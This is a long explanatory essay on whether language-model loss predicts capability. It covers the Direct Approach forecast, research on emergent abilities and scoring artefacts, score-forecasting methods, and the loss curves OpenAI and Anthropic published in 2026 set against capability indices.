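Fooling a human judge is also weaker evidence of competence than fooling an ideal judge, who would notice any flaw that real papers don't have. A judge who picks up one clue in 53 might miss the one wrong step that ruins a proof. The slower we assume judges to be, the less compute a model needs to fool them, but the weaker its success is as evidence of the quality of its work. Science also involves experiments, and a convincing report is no use if nobody carried out the experiment.

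Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that a model can be distinguishable from people and still be as capable as they are. For example, a program that plays Go far better than any person is easy to tell from a human player. They therefore present the compute figure as an upper limit on what a capable model needs, since developers may find a method that takes less compute than imitating people.

Post-training with reinforcement learning can improve a model's results while making its text less human, because it rewards answers that work, whether or not a person would have written them. Letting a model reason at length before it answers has a similar effect. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI says that such reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity. The Direct Approach uses only the base model's loss, so it leaves out both kinds of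 gain.

### The forecasts in late 2026

Epoch AI combined the compute estimates with projections of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress to estimate when someone could train "transformative AI", which it defines as AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution if widely deployed. The default settings gave a 10% chance by 2025, a median of 2029 and a 57% chance by 2030. Because the method produces an upper limit, Epoch AI used its judgement to shift the whole distribution towards lower compute, and the dates depend partly on that adjustment.

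In 2024, the research group Convergence Analysis found that reasonable-looking changes to the model's slowdown and required length could delay the median by decades. When it put the corrected Chinchilla scaling law into an earlier version of the model, the predicted dates moved closer. Epoch AI warned readers not to take the output as its authors' overall view, and Besiroglu's was very different. The listing for *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), a podcast with him and a colleague, gives their timelines as 2045 or later.

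A median of 2029 looks much more plausible now, in December 2026, than it did then. One reason is the acceleration in OpenAI's loss that Cotra and Denain measured. Another is OpenAI's statement, relayed by overfeed.news, that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

However, progress has not followed the path the Direct Approach describes. Even with the highest possible floor and a slowdown of 53, Astra's base model could imitate OpenAI's code for only about 4,200 tokens, less than the length of a paper, before a human judge caught it. This comparison is rough, because the slowdown is a guess and code is not scientific prose. Still, a model with about the same loss was already doing original mathematics. That is consistent with the Direct Approach as an upper limit, but it means that if we waited for a model's text to become indistinguishable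 from ours, we would be warned very late. If transformative AI does arrive around 2029, the forecast will have got the date right despite leaving out post-training, one of the main reasons for the progress.

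## Do abilities appear when loss falls below a certain value?

If particular abilities appeared at particular losses, loss could give an earlier warning than the Direct Approach does. Suppose models could plan a cyberattack only once their loss on OpenAI's code fell below 0.74. A drop from 0.761 to 0.732 would then matter a lot, while an equal drop from 0.80 to 0.771 might change very little.

Researchers have argued for years about whether abilities appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. By that definition, extrapolating the scores of smaller models isn't enough to predict an emergent ability.

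### A threshold in the loss

Size is a poor guide to what a model has learned, because a small model trained on enough good data can beat a much larger one. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for thresholds in loss, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, using the same tokenizer, architecture and mixture of English and Chinese text. They trained three of these models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested them on 12 tasks after about every 43 billion tokens.

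On each task, models of all sizes followed the same curve of score against loss. On eight tasks, including trivia, reading comprehension and common-sense questions, scores improved steadily from the beginning. The other four tasks were the exam questions of MMLU, a Chinese equivalent called C-Eval, the school maths problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, all three models did no better than random guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores began to climb.

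Scores rise gradually past the threshold rather than jumping. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%, and a model just past the threshold scores only slightly more. If a 0.029 drop in loss took a model past the threshold, its results would barely change. The agreement between the four thresholds is weaker evidence than it seems, because the four tasks are two pairs of similar tasks. And the threshold of 2.2 applies only to that text and tokenizer, so we can't compare it with OpenAI's 0.761. Du and colleagues acknowledge this last point, and they don't claim that larger models must run into further thresholds.

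The MMLU threshold may come partly from the format of the questions. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, note that models need several billion parameters before they can answer multiple-choice questions by naming a letter. Much smaller models already show steady progress if the test instead checks which answer's full text the model assigns the highest probability. Du and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation, since RACE, a reading test in a similar multiple-choice format, showed no threshold. They think the difficulty of the questions explains the difference.

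### Jumps that come from the scoring

A sudden jump in a score doesn't require a sudden change in the model. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most reported jumps come from harsh scoring rules. If a task has n steps, all of them must be right, and the model gets each one right with probability p independently of the others, then

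success rate = p^n = e^(−n × loss per step)

because the loss on a step is −ln p. The success rate can shoot up while p rises smoothly.

| Accuracy per step | Loss per step | Success on 20 steps | Success on 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.051 | 36% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 82% | 13% |
| 99.5% | 0.005 | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 98% | 82% |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% increases the success rate on a 200-step task from 13% to 37%. The loss per step falls by only 0.005 nats, about a sixth of OpenAI's 0.029 gap. However, we can't apply the same calculation to OpenAI's gap, because it is an average over all the tokens in a body of code, and most of those tokens could have been different without causing a failure.

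Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models' accuracy at multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers seemed to jump at the largest size. When the researchers scored the same answers by the number of wrong digits, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, they also found that even the smallest models got entire answers right more often than chance. A 100-question test can't reliably detect a success rate of one in 1,000, so a model with a weak ability can appear to have none.

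They then examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks that had supplied many of the reported jumps. Over 92% of the jumps occurred under two of its 39 main scoring rules. One gives credit only if the answer matches a target exactly, and the other only if the model's top choice is the right option. The researchers also made ordinary image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

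### Why a jump in the score can still matter

Scoring that gives no credit for partial success is often realistic. A proof is invalid if one step is false, and an attack that requires 200 undetected steps fails at the first mistake. Suppose an evaluator lets a model try such an attack 100 times. At 95% accuracy per step, the model will almost certainly fail every time, but at 99% it will succeed about 13 times. The danger goes from negligible to serious while accuracy per step rises by four percentage points, which would look like steady progress to someone who measured the steps separately.

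Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation therefore makes some jumps easier to predict, but no less important. By the formula, halving a model's error rate per step from 1% to 0.5% doubles the length of task it can complete half of the time, from 69 steps to 138.

To forecast with this formula, an evaluator has to know what the steps are. The formula also assumes that every error is fatal and independent of the others. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better than the formula predicts. A model that is right 99.5% of the time on average, but always fails at one particular step, will never finish a task that includes that step.

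### Jumps that remain under smoother scoring

Du and colleagues repeated their MMLU and C-Eval measurements with two continuous scores. One of them, the probability the model gave to the right answer, stayed flat until loss fell to the same threshold.

The second, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options, so lower is better. Schaeffer and colleagues had used this score to make jumps disappear in LaMDA, a family of Google models. It also improved before the threshold in Du and colleagues' models, but the score can improve smoothly without a model getting better at the task. A model that puts 70% on an option picked at random, and 10% on each of the other three, has an average Brier score of 1.02. If it learns only to give each option 25%, its score improves to 0.75. Du and colleagues point out that their models did no better than 0.75 until they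 reached the threshold.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to add numbers, varying only the random seed, and tested them on sums of a different length from those in training. The results fell into two clusters instead of spreading around an average. The clusters remained when the study replaced exact matching with a continuous score, the highest loss on any single token of the answer.

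*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) proposes that sudden gains occur when a model learns which parts of the preceding text to attend to for a particular task. The researchers could make an ability appear earlier by altering a small set of the model's attention components. Larger models seem to gain such abilities sooner because they learn these attention patterns faster on average. This fits the theory that a smooth loss curve is made of many small, abrupt steps.

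If frontier models work the same way, there may be no exact loss at which an ability appears. A lower loss would make the ability more likely, and two models with the same loss could differ in whether they have it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, concludes that some jumps become gradual when performance is measured with continuous scores, but others remain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, adds that a change inside a model and the matching change in its behaviour need not happen at the same time or be equally abrupt. The strongest evidence that real jumps exist comes from small models and simple tasks.

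### Forecasting scores in two steps

Developers would like to know what a model will be able to do before they pay to train it. One way is to predict the loss from the compute, using a scaling law, and then predict the task score from the loss. For the second step, researchers usually fit an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(k × (L − M)))

Here L is the loss, b is the score from guessing, a is the difference between b and the best possible score, M is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between the two, and k sets how steeply accuracy rises as loss falls. Models with a high loss score about as well as guessing. As the loss falls past M, accuracy rises quickly, then levels off as fewer questions remain that the model gets wrong.

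On such a curve, how much a given loss gap changes the score depends on where the gap falls. Suppose a four-option test has a guessing score of 25%, a maximum of 100% and a steepness of 10 per nat (an invented figure). A gap of 0.029 nats adds 5.4 points if it straddles the midpoint, but only 0.4 points if it starts 0.4 nats above the midpoint or ends 0.4 nats below it. OpenAI has not published a curve linking its code loss to any task, so outsiders cannot do this calculation for its two models.

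An influential early forecast skipped the loss altogether. OpenAI made two separate predictions for GPT-4, described in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It predicted the model's final loss on its own codebase, the same kind of measurement that Pachocki published in 2026, using models with no more than a ten-thousandth of the compute. For HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, it went directly from compute to results. It fitted a power law to models with no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

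average of −ln(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where C is the compute and α and k are constants. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training finished. It reported very accurate results for the third-easiest group and almost as good results for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

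Meta used the two-step method to forecast the accuracy of its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). It first fitted a line relating compute to the loss on the correct answers, using small models trained with up to 10^22 operations. It then fitted an S-curve relating this loss to accuracy, with its older Llama 2 models added to the data. The final model used about 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of the small models, and the forecast was only slightly too low.

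Bhagia and colleagues tried to do this for more tasks and with little compute. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using about 1% of the compute that went into the two models whose scores they wanted to predict. They used model size and the amount of training data to predict the loss on the correct answers, then used that loss to predict accuracy.

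| Forecast | Route | Compute, compared with the largest model used in the fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on HumanEval | Compute → pass rate | At least 1,000 times | No overall figure published |
| Llama 3 405B on ARC-Challenge | Compute → loss on correct answers → accuracy | About 3,800 times for the first step, less for the second, which included Llama 2 models | Slightly too low, no figure published |
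| OLMo 2 13B on eight tasks | Size and data → loss on correct answers → accuracy | About 200 times | 4.2 points on average |

The average error was 3.8 points for the other target, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. Forecasts for both models were within 2 points on four tasks, including MMLU. The forecast for ARC-Challenge was poor, with an error of about 17% of the true score. Errors tended to be larger on tasks where a small model's loss fluctuated most between its last saved versions.

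These two-step forecasts mostly use the loss on correct answers to test questions, whereas OpenAI's published figure is the loss on a general body of code. Bhagia and colleagues also tried using the loss on ordinary web text. This cut the forecast error on ARC-Challenge for the 7-billion-parameter model from 16.9% to 1.4%, but raised the error on MMLU for the 13-billion-parameter model from 0.7% to 5.0%. General loss can therefore work well, but the best loss to use depends on the task.

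### How reliable the forecasts are

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang et al., 2024) is one of several papers that report a roughly straight-line relation between benchmark scores and some simple function of the loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho checked how general such relations are by re-examining 46 tasks from an earlier study. They found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or had no trend.

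Their other results are relevant to OpenAI's choice of test text. They compared models trained on two public web collections, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, RedPajama looked like the better training data when they measured loss on web text, but C4 looked better when they measured loss on code. Comparing models by their loss on code may therefore be misleading for tasks that have little to do with code.

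Lourie and colleagues relied on existing models and test results, and some of the irregularity comes from how the experiments were set up. The 39% therefore shouldn't be read as the share of abilities that are predictable in principle. For example, performance on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, showed no trend in one group of models because their losses were too close together, but it did in a group with a wider range of losses. The researchers expect that better methods could make some of the other tasks predictable.

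*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traced the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores from loss to the probability that models give to wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 5% and the most likely wrong answer 4%, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options. A better model gives them 10% and 12%. Its loss on the right answer is 0.69 nats lower, but it gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster has to predict the wrong answers' probabilities as well.

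The most encouraging recent result also comes from predicting scores directly from compute, without using the loss. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They used a formula much like OpenAI's and compared it with the two-step method. The direct forecasts had an average error of 2.0% of the true score, against 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-step method. The two-step curves often fitted the training data better but extrapolated worse, because errors in the predicted loss carried over into the predicted score. In a separate breakdown over all 12 benchmarks, the direct method's average error was higher, at 4.7%, and its error on a programming test called LBPP was 13.4%.

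Bhagia and colleagues had found the reverse. When they predicted accuracy in a single step, their average error exceeded 30 points. The results are hard to compare because the studies used different formulas, and Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated to at most 6.7 times the compute of the models they had fitted. Compute is also useful for predicting accuracy only if the training recipe stays the same. Krajewski and colleagues' models scored at chance on code and maths when trained on C4 alone.

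These successful forecasts apply to tasks that smaller models can already do some of the time. This limits their value as warnings, because the most worrying case is an ability that smaller models don't show at all. OpenAI left out the hardest problems because it couldn't estimate very low pass rates. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their curves only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, and Bhagia and colleagues used the question format in which small models already show progress. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) adds that earlier methods had not been tested on hard reasoning tasks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming.

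### Whether equal loss means equal ability

Two models with a loss of 0.732 might have the same abilities, even if nobody can predict what those abilities will be. The evidence for this is good when both models learned from the same data. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared models' losses on pretraining text with their losses on tasks, and found that the pretraining data determined the relation between the two. The relation changed little with model size, tokenizer or training settings, or even between Llama and Mamba, which have radically different architectures.

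Lourie later moved closer to this view. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that loss fully captures capability if the data is fixed, even when the capability is hard to predict. They tested this on two ways of arranging a model's layers, and scores on several easy tasks followed the same trend for both. They stress that changing the data breaks this link between loss and capability.

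*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found the same pattern in models with 14 million to 600 million parameters. Some were trained on the same text several times and others on paraphrases of it, but on every task the results for all the models fell on a single curve when plotted against bits per byte. In *ShapleyLaw* (2026), a study of multilingual training, the correlations between loss and accuracy on six English tasks ranged from −0.909 to −0.997.

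Such correlations are less informative about two models with similar losses. When losses vary widely, the correlation can be close to −1 despite some scatter, because the overall trend is much larger. Over a gap as small as OpenAI's, the scatter can be as large as the expected improvement. As a rough estimate of that improvement, 0.029 nats would correspond to about 0.9 points at the rate in Hang and colleagues' experiment (2.5 points for about 0.08 nats), or about 8 points at the rate in the comparison of Chinchilla with Gopher (over 7 points for 0.026 nats). Both rates come from models far weaker than Astra, on other texts and other tests.

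Several controlled experiments have found exceptions to the rule even with the same training data:

- *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) compared two training methods on models with 130 million parameters. Their losses differed by 0.017, but one won four of seven tasks and the other three, and their average scores were 41.7% and 42.0%. Models this small are close to guessing on several of the tasks, so this is weak evidence about larger ones.
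- *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) trained two models on the same 250 billion tokens. One had 64 layers, and the other had 256 layers that were half as wide. The model with fewer, wider layers had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on tasks.
- *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied only weight decay, a setting that keeps shrinking a model's parameters during training. Lower loss usually came with better results on tasks. But in three of the five groups of models, some with a lower loss did worse.
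- *Nexus* (2026) reports a training method that improves results on tasks while leaving the pretraining loss nearly unchanged.

The idea behind Nexus appeared earlier in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2023), in which Hong Liu and colleagues showed that models with nearly identical losses can differ substantially on tasks. They attributed this to implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to settle on one solution rather than another when both fit the text equally well. Du and colleagues objected that the theory applies only to models whose loss is close to the minimum, and they thought large models were far from it. The objection may weaken as frontier models approach that minimum, but nobody knows how close they are.

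Further training can also make models that looked equal perform differently, or reverse their ranking. Springer and colleagues (2025) found that pretraining a model for longer can make it harder to adapt afterwards. After instruction tuning, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Du and colleagues tested their models only by prompting, so their single curve doesn't rule this out. After post-training, companies' models with similar base losses can differ far more than the models in these experiments.

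These exceptions are all small in absolute terms, and none involves a model with a much lower loss that is much less capable. A large fall in loss on fixed text is still good evidence of general improvement. But for a gap of 0.029, differences in data, architecture or training settings could cancel the expected gain or multiply it.

### What GPT-3's perplexity told anyone

This research matters in practice because it tests whether we can use a smooth loss curve to predict what models will do. In late 2021, two camps in the AI safety community argued about this, using GPT-3 as the example. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, expected abrupt changes. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, expected mostly continuous progress that forecasters could extrapolate.

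Someone on Christiano's side had charted language models' perplexity on the Penn Treebank, an old collection of newspaper text. GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend. On this view, GPT-3 was impressive but not very surprising.

The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the chart measured the wrong thing, because nothing about a given perplexity showed that a model at that level would be useful when a slightly worse one was nearly useless. Gwern argued that the forecasters could extend the line but couldn't say at what loss a model would be able to hack computers, when it would solve puzzles like the one about the councilmen and the demonstrators, or how much money another 0.01 would be worth. Yudkowsky agreed, and suspected the other side of misleading people by pointing to a smooth trend in an underlying measure and then promising that the visible effects would be smooth too.

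Christiano answered that forecasters could extrapolate benchmark scores and revenue, not just perplexity, and that he was happy to do so. He said that if Yudkowsky's side expected sudden jumps, it should name some in advance and bet on them. Another participant pointed out that Google had found a nearly linear relation between a chatbot's perplexity and how sensible and specific people judged its replies to be. Someone else compared perplexity with the falling price of transistors, arguing that nobody could have predicted the iPhone from a chart of transistor density, but the chart did show that large changes were still to come.

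Yudkowsky returned to the point in November 2026, when OpenAI published its losses. He wrote, in a remark thezvi quotes, that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss on the chart. Forecasters have predicted some scores, including GPT-4's results on HumanEval, but OpenAI made that forecast from compute and left out the hardest problems. There seems to be no published forecast that models would begin producing original mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. People who trusted the trend were right that more capabilities were coming. But Yudkowsky's remark also applies to those who, like him, expected jumps, because they couldn't say at which loss the jumps would happen.

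## Do the loss curves published by OpenAI and Anthropic track capability?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough figures to compare loss with capability after the fact, though nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Over several years, models with lower losses have mostly been more capable. Over shorter periods, the link is weak. OpenAI's models improved greatly in 2024 and early 2025 while their loss barely changed. When the loss began to fall fast in 2026, their capability scores did not rise any faster.

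### OpenAI's series

The series that Pachocki published on 22 November 2026 runs from GPT-3.5 to the unreleased model, and every loss was measured on the same code. Pachocki also tied particular abilities to particular losses. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) lists them as follows.

| Loss | Model | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
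| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Effective step-by-step reasoning, which led to OpenAI's reasoning models |
| Below 0.8 | Models from 2026 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| About 0.76 | The level of GPT-6.2 Astra (0.761) | Solving one long-open mathematical problem after another |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | None yet | New abilities that nobody can name, and that existing tests may not detect |

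The last row is a forecast. The unreleased model, at 0.732, is 0.032 nats above the top of that range. At the 2026 pace, which METR puts at 0.156 nats a year, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about 11 weeks and 0.68 in four months. At the earlier pace of 0.022 nats a year, it would take about 17 and 28 months. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI thinks another burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

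The other rows describe finished products, but the losses are those of their base models. ChatGPT could hold a conversation partly because OpenAI had post-trained it to. Pachocki thinks prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mostly draw out capabilities the model learned in pretraining. Even if he is right, the loss doesn't measure how much of that capability a developer has drawn out so far.

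杨 reports that Pachocki also concedes that companies use different test data, that the measure doesn't correspond to any practical task, and that nobody knows the entropy of the text, which is the lowest average loss a model can reach. Pachocki expects small reductions in loss to bring large gains in intelligence as models approach that limit.

### Anthropic's series

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's curve. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 lists its values in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus had 0.295 about a year later. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had 0.279. Mythos Preview had 0.250 in April 2026, and Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, has 0.237.

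Anthropic also disclosed three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026, with losses of 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225. The November model is the most capable one the company uses internally. Like OpenAI's unreleased model, it has a somewhat lower loss than the best model the company sells.

Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 and Astra's 0.761 can't be compared directly. Each company measured its models on its own code, and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that they also used different units. The units alone could explain the threefold difference. If we assume OpenAI's tokens averaged four bytes, Astra's 0.761 nats per token would be 0.274 bits per byte, which is within Anthropic's range.

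oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) says that only the slopes of the two curves can be compared. Even that is generous, because a slope is also expressed in units of loss. Percentages avoid the problem of units but not the problem of unknown floors. Anthropic's November model has a loss 5.1% below Fable 5.2's, and OpenAI's unreleased model has a loss 3.8% below Astra's, so Anthropic's step looks bigger. But suppose the floor is 0.10 for Anthropic's code and 0.60 for OpenAI's (invented figures). Then Anthropic removed 9% of the excess loss and OpenAI removed 18%. We can compare the shapes of the curves, such as when each one bends, but not how far each company has come.

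### How ECI and AECI are built

To check loss against capability, we need a measure of capability that covers both weak and strong models. No single benchmark does, because a test that is hard enough for Fable 5.2 would have given Claude 1 a score near zero. Epoch AI's capability index (ECI) gets around this by combining many benchmarks with item response theory, a method that exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers. In its usual form, the method assumes that

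expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

The software uses the known scores to jointly estimate one capability value for each model and a difficulty and a steepness, s, for each benchmark. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reference page on the method, a model can take any subset of the tests, as long as the tests have enough models in common to link them.

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1, a model with a capability of 127 would score 21%, one with 137 would score 43%, and one with 149 would score 71%. A ten-point gap in capability makes a large difference to scores on a benchmark of medium difficulty, but almost none on one that is very easy or very hard for both models.

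AECI is Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. According to *Epoch AI*, a page on the same reference site, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's software and fitted it to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, using hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models have results on both the public and the internal benchmarks, so the two sets are only weakly linked, and AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores.

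### Loss and capability side by side

The following figures come from 机器之心, with release dates added for OpenAI's models. Losses can be compared only within a company.

| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
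| **Anthropic** | | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
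| Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The correlation between loss and AECI across OpenAI's five models is −0.88, but it depends on Astra. Without Astra it is +0.08, so loss is almost unrelated to capability among the other four models. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of those four but ranks third on capability.

Loss tracks scores much more closely across Anthropic's seven models from 2026, with a correlation of −0.95. However, the unreleased model from August has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scores 1.6 points less. It has almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, which came out later and scores 3.6 points more. Time also confounds the correlation, since the newer models generally had both better pretraining and better post-training.

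The two companies' scores are not fully comparable either. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration, so the three-point difference between Astra and Fable 5.2 may partly reflect elicitation.

Loss may still be a better guide to capability than the size of the training run. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 were each trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan thinks training methods have improved so fast that total compute is now a much worse guide to capability than pretraining loss.

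### What loss leaves out

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. The difference comes from what OpenAI did after pretraining, mainly training o1 to reason at length before it answers.

As an invented example, suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a four-step problem when it has to answer immediately. If it writes out the steps and gets each one right 98% of the time, it reaches the right answer 92% of the time. Writing out a step gives the model more computation to spend on the problem and lets it use the result in later steps. The model can't do this when its loss is measured, because loss scores its immediate prediction of each token in a text that somebody else wrote.

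Reinforcement learning doesn't change the base model's loss, but it makes this kind of reasoning more reliable because the model gets better at checking its work and abandoning approaches that aren't working.

Raschka adds a third factor, the harness, which is the software around a model that lets it apply its knowledge, for example by running code and reading the results. A better harness can raise a model's scores without changing the model.

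The three Sonnet models are a second case of equal loss, and this time a single company measured both the loss and the capability. Their AECI rose by 2.9 points from the first model to the second, and by 7.6 from the second to the third, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was Anthropic's first model that could reason at length before answering.

For GPT-4.5, OpenAI made a larger base model with a lower loss but did not train it to reason at length. It scored 10 points above GPT-4o and 12 below o3. This suggests that the lower loss helped, but that the work that turned GPT-4o's level of pretraining into o3 helped about twice as much. According to Ivanov, the best score on the public index rises by 16.6 points a year, so if the two scales are similar, the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 is about 16 months of progress for the whole field.

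Faisal reports that Kaplan concludes loss sets a rough lower limit on what a model can do but no upper limit, which fits the table. A developer with a good base model can count on at least the abilities that ordinary post-training brings out, but may get far more out of the same model a year later. This conclusion also bears on the disagreement between Pachocki and Kaplan about whether loss could serve as a limit on AI development.

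### The bend in OpenAI's curve

The two straight lines that Cotra and Denain fitted to OpenAI's losses meet in February 2026. If t is the date in years and T is February 2026, the fit is

loss = c − 0.022 × t − 0.134 × max(0, t − T)

where c is a constant. The last term is zero before the break. After it, the two slopes add up to 0.156 nats a year, which is 7.1 times the earlier rate.

The loss clearly began to fall faster, but how much faster is uncertain, and other ways of fitting the trend give ratios between four and ten. One reason is that the loss fell unevenly in the earlier period. It dropped by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then hardly moved for years, so the estimate depends mostly on whether the earlier period includes GPT-3.5. A line from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to o3 in April 2025 falls by about 0.037 a year, which makes the later rate roughly four times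 as fast. A line that starts from GPT-4 falls by about 0.004 a year, which makes the later rate about 40 times as fast.

Some of the 13 figures may also not be independent. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, as we would expect if they share a base model. If they do, counting it twice makes the flat stretch look better supported than it is. It would also help to compare the two-line fit with other shapes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares seven kinds of trend in capability scores, from a constant rate to exponential growth. One allows a break, but only if the improvement in fit outweighs a penalty for the extra complexity.

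Most of the 0.029-nat difference between Astra and the unreleased model could also come from the ordinary delay between training a model and releasing it. Raschka describes the horizontal axis of OpenAI's chart as the date of release or evaluation. A public model must go through post-training and safety testing between pretraining and release, while an internal model can go on the chart as soon as OpenAI has measured it. At 0.156 nats a year, a two-month lag accounts for 0.026 nats. Anthropic's internal models are also ahead of its public ones. In August it had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.238, while Fable 5.1, released that month, had 0.248.

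### Whether the bend is real

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but thinks it is possible, partly because the test set is small. The measurement could have produced the shape in at least three ways.

The first is the change of tokenizer. OpenAI used cl100k for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and switched to o200k from GPT-4o onwards, and the chart may not correct for the switch. The newer tokenizer has about twice the vocabulary, so its tokens tend to be longer and harder to predict. Suppose it splits OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would then be about 0.96 in the newer tokens, and the fall from GPT-4 to GPT-4o would be about 0.05 instead of less than 0.01. Correcting for this would make the early decline steeper and reduce the sevenfold acceleration to about fourfold. The real effect is probably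 smaller, because the newer tokenizer reduces token counts most in languages other than English. The switch also couldn't explain anything that happened after 2024.

Training data is another possible cause. According to Ivanov, Ord objects that recent models train on more code, so a test on code exaggerates their progress. Ivanov's comparison of code with web text in open models is evidence against this, but it can't rule out that OpenAI changed its mix of training data in early 2026.

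The test code could also favour newer models. OpenAI uses a fixed snapshot of its codebase, and outsiders don't know when it dates from. If it relies on libraries that appeared in 2025, models trained on text about those libraries will predict it better. If OpenAI's recent models wrote some of the code, a new model trained on similar text may predict their style easily. With a small test set, one such quirk could visibly change the average.

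None of these seems large enough to produce the whole bend. The loss fell by 0.115 between GPT-4.5 and Astra, which is four times the gap between Astra and OpenAI's unreleased model. The later models can also do mathematics that GPT-4.5 could not.

### What could have caused it

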